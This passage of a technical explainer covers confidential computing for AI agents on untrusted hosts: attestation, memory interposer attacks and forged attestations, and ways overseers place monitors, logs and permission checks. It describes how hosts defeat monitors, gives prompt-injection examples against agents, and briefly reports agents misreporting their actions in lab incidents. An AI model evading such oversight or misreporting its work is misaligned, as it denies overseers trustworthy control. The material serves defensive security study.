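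The host starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine collects attestations from the processor and the GPUs and sends them to the key server. The key server confirms that the chips are genuine, that the measurement matches and that debugging is off. It then encrypts the key that decrypts the weights so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link. It receives the password and the payment key in the same way, and the agent starts work.

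If the host had first added a line to the harness to copy the payment key to a file, the measurement would have changed. The key server would not have released anything, and the host would have had only an encrypted file. The host's software cannot add the line later either, because it cannot write to the virtual machine's private memory.

Running the harness inside the TEE also protects the model's input, which proofs of inference take as given. The harness opens its own encrypted connection to the bank's website, so the host cannot change the balance before the model reads it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of protection shows which source the data came from, but not whether the source is right.

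The host can still see which servers the agent contacts, when, and how much data it sends. It can delay or drop messages. It can also start the image twice, and both copies would produce valid attestations. The key server can prevent this by releasing the keys only once, but the overseer then has to approve every restart after a crash. The host can also copy the agent's encrypted disk and restore that copy later, even though it cannot read the contents. If the harness keeps its list of completed payments on that disk, the agent might pay the same bill twice. The overseer should keep the list on a server that the host does not control.

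### Who holds the key

The example follows the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The paper considers a model owner, a user with private data and a service provider that runs the machines, none of whom trusts the others. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, network and storage.

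Much of the protection depends on where the key server runs, and the paper compares three places:

- **The cloud provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check attestations. But the provider runs the service and could bypass its rules. An intruder who took over the model owner's cloud account could also edit the rules and decrypt the weights without going near the TEE.
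- **A machine that the model owner controls.** The provider can no longer change the rules. However, the owner has to build a secure key server and check attestations correctly, and a mistake in the check could let a malicious program pass.
- **Inside the TEE.** The TEE creates the key, which never leaves it. This is difficult to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key when they restart.

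The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls for keeping keys inside the TEE for models that need the report's two highest security levels. Those levels are for models with dangerous capabilities and are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable governments. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when the inference service has to load the weights.

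Even with a well-placed key server, the overseer has to trust the companies that make the hardware. Anyone who obtained their signing keys could forge attestations, and a flaw in the processor or GPU could expose the memory. In some systems the hardware company is also the host. Amazon's Nitro system, one of the paper's main examples, uses hardware and a hypervisor that Amazon designed. A customer who wants protection from Amazon therefore still has to trust Amazon, although the company promises that its staff have no access and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design.

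The paper also quotes an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which aims to make attacks on a TEE no longer "economically or logically viable". This goal depends partly on the cost of an attack, so it is less reassuring when the target is a frontier model, which could justify a more expensive attack. The host in the example also has a complete copy of the encrypted weights and can keep it until somebody leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

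### Knowing what the measurement stands for

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. A program that sends its secrets straight to the host can still have a genuine attestation. An attestation is useful only after somebody has read the source code and confirmed that the measured file was built from it.

The second task is hard because compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files. This happens when the tools insert the date or fetch newer versions of a library. The files have different hashes, and nobody can tell a harmless difference from a hidden change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, which turn the same source into exactly the same file every time. The model owner, the provider and the users can then each build the program and check that they get the published measurement. Every stage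 has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final image.

If this isn't possible, the paper suggests using software tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on a program that a trusted outsider has already checked.

An overseer who builds the image alone also benefits from repeating the build on a separate machine. Without the second build, an overseer whose first machine has a compiler altered by an intruder might approve the measurement of a program that leaks the weights.

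Agents make this harder because their software is large and changes often. The image may include Linux, Python, GPU drivers and hundreds of libraries, and a flaw in any of them could expose the secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing everything the program doesn't need. The overseer must also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, since a host could otherwise start one of them and receive the keys. The startup measurement also doesn't cover later changes. If the agent installs a package after an hour's work, the attestation still describes the original software.

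NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide for companies that host other companies' encrypted models, says the parties usually don't need to read all of each other's proprietary code. They can instead agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and rules for logging, though high-security systems may still need source review or reproducible builds. A signature shows who released a file, so this arrangement works for a customer who already trusts the signer, but it gives little protection if the signer is dishonest or has lost control of the signing key.

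The GPU is also hard to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary and highly complex. The researchers had to reconstruct the design before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Even an overseer who publishes all of the harness code still depends on GPU firmware that few outsiders have examined.

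### How much speed it costs

Cryptographic proofs of inference take at least 40 times as much computation as inference itself, while a TEE adds very little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with confidential computing switched on and off on one server, which had an Intel processor with TDX and eight B200 GPUs.

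| Job | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPU, but it delays communication between the processor and the GPU. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Combining many commands into one removes most of this delay. The large loss on unmodified software had a related cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still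 copying the last one, but confidential computing forced the GPU to wait. Asad and Grunseid removed this wait by moving the copying to a separate worker.

Encrypting the links between GPUs reduced their capacity by 10% to 18%, and software changes cannot remove this overhead. The effect depends on the job. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt.

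Agents often read long documents and write short commands, so their slowdown may be larger than the headline figures. In a test with 32,000-token inputs and 256-token answers, one model lost 14.5% of its speed. Another lost 1.9%, because Asad and Grunseid had split it across the GPUs in a way that needed less communication.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reported losses of 1% to 7.5% in its own tests of a newer GPU, the B300. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start the virtual machine and attest it, but NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once, at startup, and does not delay individual requests. Neither set of tests examined whether the protection works.

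### What an attestation leaves out

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software with particular settings. It doesn't cover several things an overseer might assume it does.

- **Where the machine is.** A chip produces the same attestation in a guarded data centre as in somebody's garage. Location needs separate evidence.
- **Whether the software has flaws.** A program with a serious bug has a perfectly valid measurement. If the harness writes customers' documents to an unprotected log, the TEE will run it exactly as written.
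- **Whether the model behaves well.** The measured software can check the hash of the weights, which confirms that the right model is running. The right model can still make bad decisions. The overseer can include safety checks in the measured software, but the attestation doesn't show that they work.
- **Whether the host will keep the machine running.** NVIDIA says plainly that the operator can still turn the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it.

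If the host cuts the power, the secrets should remain safe. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that temporary keys protect the virtual machine's and GPU's memory, and that the system destroys these keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. But the agent loses any work it has not saved elsewhere.

### Threat models

Chip makers publish threat models, which list the attacks a product should resist. NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, covers attacks by the host's software, attempts to restore old software or data, and attacks on the encryption. It also covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that monitors the connections between chips. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

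NVIDIA promises less in the guide for hosting encrypted models. It excludes all physical attacks, both basic and sophisticated. It also excludes side channels (indirect leaks through things like timing), flaws in the software inside the virtual machine, and compromised administrators of the key server. An overseer who has read only the white paper might therefore expect more physical protection than the guide offers.

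How much the exclusion matters depends on the host. A large cloud company has guards, locked racks and records of who enters, so its customers rely on those measures as well as on the chip. A stranger who rents out a computer at home can open the case at any time without anyone knowing.

For models that need its two highest security levels, RAND's report requires TEEs to protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA's guide does not promise this protection, so a developer who follows RAND's advice would need to get it elsewhere, most likely from the building's security.

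## Does that promise hold against someone who can open the machine?

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, to get around the encryption of a server's memory. The researchers also obtained keys that sign attestations in two of the attacks. With such a key, a host can claim protection that its machine doesn't have.

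### Three attacks

The attacks affect Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's older SGX, which protects a single program. SGX also matters for TDX because Intel uses SGX programs to sign TDX attestations. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Protection broken | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it or restore old contents |
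| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

KU Leuven researchers developed Battering RAM, a memory interposer, with the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, it manipulates signals between the processor and the memory modules to reach locations that should stay protected. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it can also corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy. An attacker might then be able to roll back an agent's list of completed payments, even if the harness kept the list in private memory.

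The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records signals. The Hacker News put the cost of the equipment, including the recording instrument, at about $1,000. Intel's 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail* says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to Intel's 3rd generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4.

Newer servers therefore seemed safe until four weeks later, when Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out the same kind of attack on DDR5 machines in *TEE.fail*. Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. An earlier research team had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand instruments, which they describe as within reach of a hobbyist.

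All three attacks require physical access to the server's memory slots. TEE.fail also requires control of the host operating system. An outsider would have to break into both the building and the software, but the host already has access to both. Reported times for TEE.fail range from three to about 15 minutes.

### Encryption that repeats itself

The attacks share a root cause in the way server processors encrypt memory. The processor works in blocks of 16 bytes. For a given key *K*, the ciphertext *c* (the scrambled data it writes) depends only on the original data *m* and the address *a*:

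*c* = *E*_*K*(*a*, *m*)

When a program writes to the same address twice, the two ciphertexts are identical if and only if the data is identical.

Suppose one block of an agent's memory records whether the overseer has approved a payment, and nothing else in the block changes. The block then has only two possible ciphertexts. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt them, but can see every time the value changes. If they work out from another clue what one of the ciphertexts means, they can read the block from then on. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, describes this as building a dictionary for each location.

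Dictionaries work only for data with few possible values. A random 16-byte key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to list. But signing software works through a key a few bits at a time, and the data it reads at each step depends on those bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from the resulting patterns. Programmers already write signing software to take the same time whatever the key is, which defeats attackers who measure timing but not those who can see ciphertexts repeat.

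Intel's earlier version of SGX for consumer PCs did not have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. It could also protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the repeating encryption as a step back that Intel took to raise that limit to one terabyte. Large AI models need that much memory.

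The chip makers have since added other defences, mostly against the host's software. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data, but an interposer can still capture it on its way to the memory module. Intel offers an option that attaches a short check value to every 64 bytes, which exposes many kinds of tampering. But an old copy stored with its old check value can still pass, and Intel lists no protection against physical replay with or without the option. Intel rates confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial", because the encryption protects only against those who see the ciphertext once, for example after stealing a module.

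Programs can make dictionaries less useful by mixing random data into the data they write. Intel warns that doing this once only makes the dictionary bigger, so the random data has to change with every write, which takes extra storage. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so machines already in use will have the weakness until their owners replace them.

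### What a stolen attestation key allows

If a host reads one password from an agent's memory, the overseer can change the password, and the damage is limited to whatever the password gave access to before the change. A stolen attestation key does more harm because overseers rely on attestations to decide which machines should receive secrets.

With a stolen attestation key, the stranger who owns the server with eight GPUs could sign a statement listing the approved measurement and a public key of their own. The overseer's key server would accept the statement and send an ordinary, unprotected program the database password, the payment key and the key that decrypts the weights. The stranger could then copy the weights, alter the agent's inputs and falsify its logs, while the overseer believed that the hardware prevented all of this.

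Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. One such key can sign any number of attestations for software that never ran. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one attestation forged by Chuang's team contained nonsense measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

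The damage can spread to machines that nobody has opened. Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, shares one master key among all its validators, so one compromised machine can expose the key even if thousands of other validators are honest. The WireTap researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the secret given to new members. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could reach the master key without forging anything, by extracting a different key from one validator's protected program.

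A forged processor attestation also undermines protection for GPUs, because the overseer relies on software inside the confidential virtual machine to connect the processor's evidence with the GPU's. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the checks while running AI workloads unprotected, and did not need to extract a key from the GPU. "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output", they said in a statement that The Hacker News quoted.

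Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they pass through main memory. On AMD machines, Chuang and colleagues obtained the signing key of a program inside the virtual machine, not the chip's attestation key. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and a forged attestation with plausible measurements looks like a genuine one.

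Attestations would also fail if somebody broke the signature algorithm itself. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It does not name the algorithms, so the public does not know whether attestation signatures are affected.

### Should chip makers cover physical attacks?

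Intel said that WireTap was outside its threat model because the attack assumed direct access to the hardware. It did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) and advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. It did not change its position after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

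NVIDIA's hosting guide excludes physical attacks too. Its white paper does cover devices that monitor the connections between chips, such as interposers, but Chuang and colleagues attached their interposer to the processor's memory. NVIDIA could therefore keep its promise about the GPU while the customer's data was exposed.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) agrees that the attacks require physical access, but argues against excluding them because this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chip makers advertise these products as protection from the machine's owner, the person who can most easily open it.

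One argument for the exclusion is that a processor can hardly protect an entire computer from physical attack, as Rob Stubbs, a reader, pointed out in a reply to Schneier. That takes tamper-resistant casing of the kind found on hardware security modules, which are specialised devices that store keys. Stubbs still considers TEEs valuable against malicious software on the same machine. Large cloud companies can also supply much of the missing physical protection themselves, with guards, biometric locks and cameras.

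In remarks quoted in the Ritual employee's assessment, Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, called it a bad idea to try to remove the need to trust the host. She defends a narrower aim for confidential computing, which is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She expects that a cloud company won't order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy its business.

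Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers of a well-guarded data centre, provided they know about the exclusion. But it leaves very little protection for customers who chose a TEE because they had no reason to trust the machine's owner, as many blockchain projects did. Chuang and colleagues describe networks that let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it was. Their operators argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. That argument had some force against hobbyists when the equipment cost $170,000, but it has almost none now that the price is $1,000.

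### Proving who keeps the machine

Processors that resist interposers would need new memory encryption, and Sakurai considers waiting for that unrealistic. Several groups have instead proposed that the attestation include a signed statement from a company confirming that it owns the machine. An overseer who trusts the company to guard its machines can then send secrets only to those machines.

Most of these schemes use each processor's unique identifier, which appears either in the attestation itself or in the chip maker's certificate for the attestation key. The identifier is useful even after a key is stolen, because the certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. A stranger who extracts the key from their own processor can sign false claims about the software, but the identifier will still be that of their processor, which is not on any data centre's list.

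AMD keeps a separate secret for each cloud provider that registers with it. A provider requests a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for a particular machine, and the machine signs its attestations with that key instead of the usual one, which comes from a secret in the chip. The signature shows which provider the machine belongs to. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving these keys for cloud providers, so a bank with its own servers probably couldn't get one.

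A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The owner, or another party that vouches for the owner, signs the statement, and Intel does not (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The overseer compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation. A moderator on Intel's forum has announced the first version of an Intel tool that extracts these identifiers (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*).

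Old endorsements are a weak point. Bronk and colleagues' format has no built-in way to cancel one, and Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a data centre sold a server after two years, the buyer could keep it at home while its endorsement remained valid for another three. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. A seller can also reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

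**TEE Anchor**, which Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany published in September 2026, is a similar scheme that is not tied to one chip maker. Any organisation can create its own certificates for the processors it manages and revoke them when it sells a machine or discovers a compromise. The prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no suitable hardware was available. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for TDX and 5.5 for SGX.

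**Data Center Execution Assurance.** This scheme, which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, published in October 2025, also covers the host's software. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the processor that records hashes of the software a server loads as it starts. In the stronger version, for customers who rent a whole physical server, it works like this:

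1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, confirming that the chip is in one of its data centres.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only if the TPM has recorded the approved firmware and hypervisor.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation.
4. The overseer sends a random number and receives two signed statements, one from the processor and one made with the new key. The overseer checks that the hash matches and that both statements describe the same startup.

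These links are meant to expose a host that runs the agent at home and forwards TPM evidence from a rented cloud server. The weaker version, for ordinary rented virtual machines, uses a TPM that the provider simulates in software, so the overseer must trust the provider to have set it up honestly.

Rezabek and colleagues proved that their protocol resists this kind of forwarding, assuming that nobody can forge a processor's signature. TEE.fail breaks that assumption for any Intel machine that an attacker can open. An overseer should therefore also check that the processor is on the provider's list, as Intel's and Sakurai's schemes do. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining their scheme with Intel's because a provider with a valid ownership endorsement could still run an altered hypervisor, which the TPM's record would reveal.

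| Scheme | What it links | Added time | Whom the overseer must trust | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | The attestation key and a cloud provider | Probably none, since it replaces the usual key | AMD and the provider | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's POE | The machine's identifier and a named owner | Probably a few milliseconds, as for TEE Anchor | Intel, the owner and whoever signs for the owner | SGX, TDX |
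| TEE Anchor | The processor's identifier and an organisation | About 5 milliseconds | The chip maker and the organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The attestation, the host's startup record and the provider's certificate | About 300 milliseconds with a simulated TPM, 550 with a physical one | Intel, the TPM and the provider | TDX so far |

The difference between 5 and 550 milliseconds, which Sakurai presents as an advantage of TEE Anchor, matters little for an agent that runs for hours, because the overseer normally checks the attestation once, before releasing the keys. The choice of scheme depends more on the hardware and on who is willing to sign.

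According to the Ritual employee, Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations include a signature from the company, but Google's did not for ordinary confidential virtual machines. The employee could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Smaller hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal also lacked a signature, though Intel's scheme would let them add one.

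### Trusting the data centre again

Every scheme in the table depends on the company that signs. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider will not open its own servers to attack them, because the harm to its reputation and future income would outweigh any gain. The same incentive makes cheating for small savings unlikely, but it is weaker when the machine holds the weights of a frontier model, which could be worth more to a thief than the provider's reputation.

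The schemes also can't protect an overseer from the company that signs the endorsement. If Anthropic were worried about SpaceX opening the machines at Colossus 1, an endorsement from SpaceX would only confirm that the machines were in SpaceX's building. Anthropic would need an arrangement that kept SpaceX's staff away from the servers or recorded every visit.

KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff as people who might have the access that Battering RAM needs. But a technician acting alone would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to the right server and get past the cameras without a colleague noticing. In a guarded building, a TEE still blocks easier attacks, such as a remote intrusion or a dishonest administrator copying memory from a desk. Somebody could also fit an interposer before the server is delivered, and both Sakurai and Rezabek's team leave that possibility out of their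 threat models.

A stranger who rents out a computer at home gains almost nothing from these schemes. The stranger can sign an endorsement for the machine, but it would only confirm that the machine is controlled by the person the overseer is worried about. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) raises the option of having an outside party certify a machine's location. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain projects and other organisations, similarly sends people to confirm that a machine is where its provider claims. But a single visit doesn't show what the owner of a home computer does the next day, and the Ritual employee doubts that checking every processor in person can work on a large scale.

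Networks that relied on open membership have largely given it up. The WireTap researchers recommended that they stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission rules or added them. Secret Network, for example, admits machines hosted on Microsoft's cloud without individual approval, while other machines must be on an approved list or be voted in. An anonymous operator can still take part by renting a server in a recognised data centre, which keeps physical possession of the machine.

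Some developers are looking for protection that works in the home. Darkbloom, a project from Eigen Labs, runs AI models on people's Apple computers and uses Apple's security chip to hold keys. It relies on the operating system to keep the owner out and does not encrypt the memory in hardware. The Ritual employee compares this barrier's strength to that of a well-secured software container. The Trustless TEE Initiative is pursuing chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, because probing tends to destroy those variations. Its programme for a signing chip alone is due to take four years.

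## Can an overseer monitor an agent through a machine it does not own?

An overseer who can't rule out a dishonest host still wants to see what the agent does and to refuse some of its actions. A monitor is a program or person that reviews the agent's steps and raises an alarm. A permission check allows or refuses a particular action, and a log records what happened. A host can make all three worthless if it can give them false information or route the agent around them.

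### Running the job twice

BOINC could send a job to a second volunteer because the input was a fixed file and repeating the calculation harmed nobody. Neither condition holds for an agent that reads emails, looks up suppliers on the web, keeps notes and pays a company's invoices. If the overseer gives this task to two hosts, the suppliers get paid twice. If the overseer re-runs the task later as a check, the websites may have changed and the invoices will already be paid, so an honest second run would do something different.

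Two runs also diverge when their inputs are identical, because rounding differences occasionally change the model's output. Suppose two honest copies have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step. The chance that they match for 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An overseer who compared the two histories would usually find a difference even though both copies were honest.

The overseer can avoid double payments by letting the copies only propose actions, and carrying out each action once when the copies agree. But some machine then has to collect the proposals, send the payment and return the same reply to both copies. The overseer has to trust that machine, so in effect it has moved the harness off the hosts' machines and is replicating only inference.

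An agent's memory causes another difficulty, because it can carry false input into much later steps. Suppose the host changes a supplier's account number on a web page the agent is reading at step 12. The agent copies the number into its notes, and at step 180 it requests a payment to that account. The model computed every step correctly, so if the overseer replays step 180 from the recorded input, the result matches. Finding the change requires comparing the input at step 12 with the real web page.

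### Checking a sample of steps

An overseer can safely replay a single step if it repeats only the model's computation and not the action that followed. If it has the weights, it can feed the recorded input to a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs, as Token-DiFR does.

Suppose a run has 200 steps and the overseer re-checks each one with a probability of 5%, which comes to about ten checks per run. If the host altered *k* steps, and a check always exposes an altered step, the chance of catching the host is

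1 − 0.95^*k*

An overseer that checks a random 5% of an agent's steps has a 5% chance of catching a single altered step, and about a 64% chance of catching at least one if twenty are altered. To have a 95% chance of catching a single alteration, the overseer would have to check 95% of the steps.

A volunteer project that caught a saboteur could throw away the bad results, but an agent's overseer may find the altered step only after the payment has left the account. A host that wants one large payment also needs to alter only one step, and that alteration will go undetected 19 times out of 20.

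The overseer can do better by choosing which steps to check. If ten of the 200 steps are payments, checking those ten before any money moves takes no more computing than the random sample, and it catches every payment request that the model did not write. MilkyWay@home did something similar when it checked every result that improved a search. The false account number from step 12 would still get through, because the model wrote that request. Dangerous steps are also hard to list in advance, because even fetching a web address can leak a password if the address contains it.

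### Where the monitor can sit

What a dishonest host can do to a monitor, log or permission check depends on where the overseer puts it.

| Place | What the host can still see | What it can alter | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's ordinary software | Everything | The monitor, its inputs and its log | Any alarm or action |
| Inside a TEE | Which servers the agent contacts, when, and how much data it sends | Nothing inside, unless it defeats the hardware | Any message, or the whole machine |
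| Separate hardware in the same building | Whatever the hardware's administrator can see | The rules, if the host is the administrator | Any message, or the whole machine |
| The overseer's own server | Whatever passes through the host's machine | Requests and replies, if the harness is on the host | Requests on their way to the server |

The easiest place to put monitoring is the host's ordinary software. Developers write rules into the agent's instructions, add checks to the harness and save a log on the local disk. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* calls such measures behavioural controls, because they influence what an agent tries to do without limiting what it can do. NVIDIA considers the harness a poor place for a security guarantee even when the machine's owner is honest, because harnesses are meant to be modified and an agent may be able to skip a check that runs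 only when the agent calls it.

An agent's own account of its work is even weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that some of the agents in a series of incidents at AI labs, including the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, had misreported what they did.

A dishonest host can defeat a monitor on its own machine without tampering with it, by showing the monitor a harmless run while the real agent does something else.

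Engineers often make logs tamper-evident by putting a hash of each entry into the next one, so that changing entry 50 changes the hash in entry 51, and so on to the end. Once the overseer has received the hash of entry 200, the host can't change that entry or any earlier one unnoticed. The host can still rewrite later entries, or the whole chain if nobody outside has a hash. It can also write a false entry in the first place, so a chain of hashes on an ordinary machine shows only that the entries covered by the overseer's latest hash haven't changed since the overseer received it.

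### Omega: a monitor inside the TEE

A TEE can protect the program that writes the log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts the agents, the model, the permission checks and the log in one confidential virtual machine. Omega uses AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, so software at one level can't access the memory of a more privileged one. In Omega's design, the most privileged level holds a small program that protects the measurements of everything loaded after it. The next level holds the orchestrator, which starts agents, checks their requests and keeps the log. The agents and the model run at the least privileged level, with no network access of their own. They must send every message to a tool or another agent through the orchestrator.

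The TEE is meant to protect the monitor from the host, and the levels are meant to protect it from the agent. An ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only against the host, so an agent that took over the operating system inside it could switch off a monitor running there.

The people who deploy an agent write rules that list the servers it may contact, the functions it may call, the permitted arguments and the maximum number of calls. The orchestrator refuses anything else. In an example from Bodea and colleagues, a user asks for a guitar, and an attacker plants the claim that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second. In another example, the attacker plants an instruction to add 1,000 to the value of a $125 transfer. The rule makes the orchestrator ask the user before any transfer, which works if the user reads the amount.

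A mistake by the person who writes such a rule can stop it from working. If the function's name were misspelled in the part of the guitar rule that counts calls, Omega would count calls to a function that doesn't exist, and the limit would never apply.

The log records when agents start and stop, what they request, what the orchestrator decided and what response came back. Omega returns the relevant part of the log to the user with the result. Omega also keeps the agents' long-term notes encrypted on the host's disk and numbers each entry with a trusted counter that only goes up. If the host restored an older copy of the notes, in which an invoice still looked unpaid, the numbers would reveal the rollback.

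Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Repeating this for every request would be slow, so Omega measures these parts once, stores the results and adds only what is new. Attesting one request's input and output takes about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify that, if the chips' own attestations are sound, a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system that computed the result.

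Bodea and colleagues measured Omega's speed on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shopping sites and other websites. Each turn took 5% to 20% less time than when every agent had its own confidential virtual machine. Omega was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers, a lighter kind of isolation. A new agent started about 181 times faster than a new confidential virtual machine. The researchers also report that the rules stopped a range of attacks from MCPSecBench, a collection of attacks on agents and their tools, and left the agents able to do their work.

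The prototype did not include the privilege levels, so Bodea and colleagues did not test whether the levels would keep the agent separate from the monitor. They did measure how long a switch between levels takes, and they estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

Omega relies on hardware that AMD and NVIDIA make and the cloud company owns. Bodea and colleagues assume that the cloud company's software is hostile but that the chips work correctly. They exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. Omega therefore suits an overseer who is worried about an intruder in the host's management software, but it gives no guarantee against a host that opens the server and forges attestations. The log also has to reach the overseer over the host's network, so the host can withhold it. A missing log is a warning sign, but a network fault can also cause one.

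### PAL\*M: attesting a conversation

Sometimes the overseer mainly needs evidence of what the model was told. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Intel's TDX and an H100 that attests individual operations on a model, including single answers. For each answer in a session, the signed statement covers hashes of the model, the new message, the conversation so far and the answer.

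With this record, an overseer that has its own copy of the conversation can detect that somebody removed an instruction or added a sentence. But a tool result that was already false when it entered the conversation gets a valid hash like any other text. For example, if a tool returned the wrong account number at step 12, the record would show that the model received that number then, which would at least show an investigator where to look.

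PAL\*M also deals with files too large for the TEE's memory. If a program hashes a file on the host's disk at the start and reads it an hour later, the host can change the file in between. PAL\*M instead hashes each record at the moment of reading. Programs that train or test models often read records in random order, and ordinary running hashes depend on the order. PAL\*M therefore turns each record *d*_*i*, together with its position *i*, into a large number *h*(*d*_*i*, *i*), and multiplies these numbers together:

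*h*(*d*_1, 1) × *h*(*d*_2, 2) × *h*(*d*_3, 3) × …

Multiplication gives the same product in any order. Including the position stops the host from handing over record 7 when the program asked for record 3. (The real calculation takes remainders after dividing by a large prime, which keeps the product short and makes it impractical to find other records with the same product.)

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but a higher one for reading from disk. A statistical analysis of a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, which is 74% longer. They give the figure as 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the longer run time. When the same collection fitted in protected memory, the overhead was 0.02%. An agent that consults a small set of documents would barely slow down, while one that searches a huge archive on the host's disk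 might slow down a lot.

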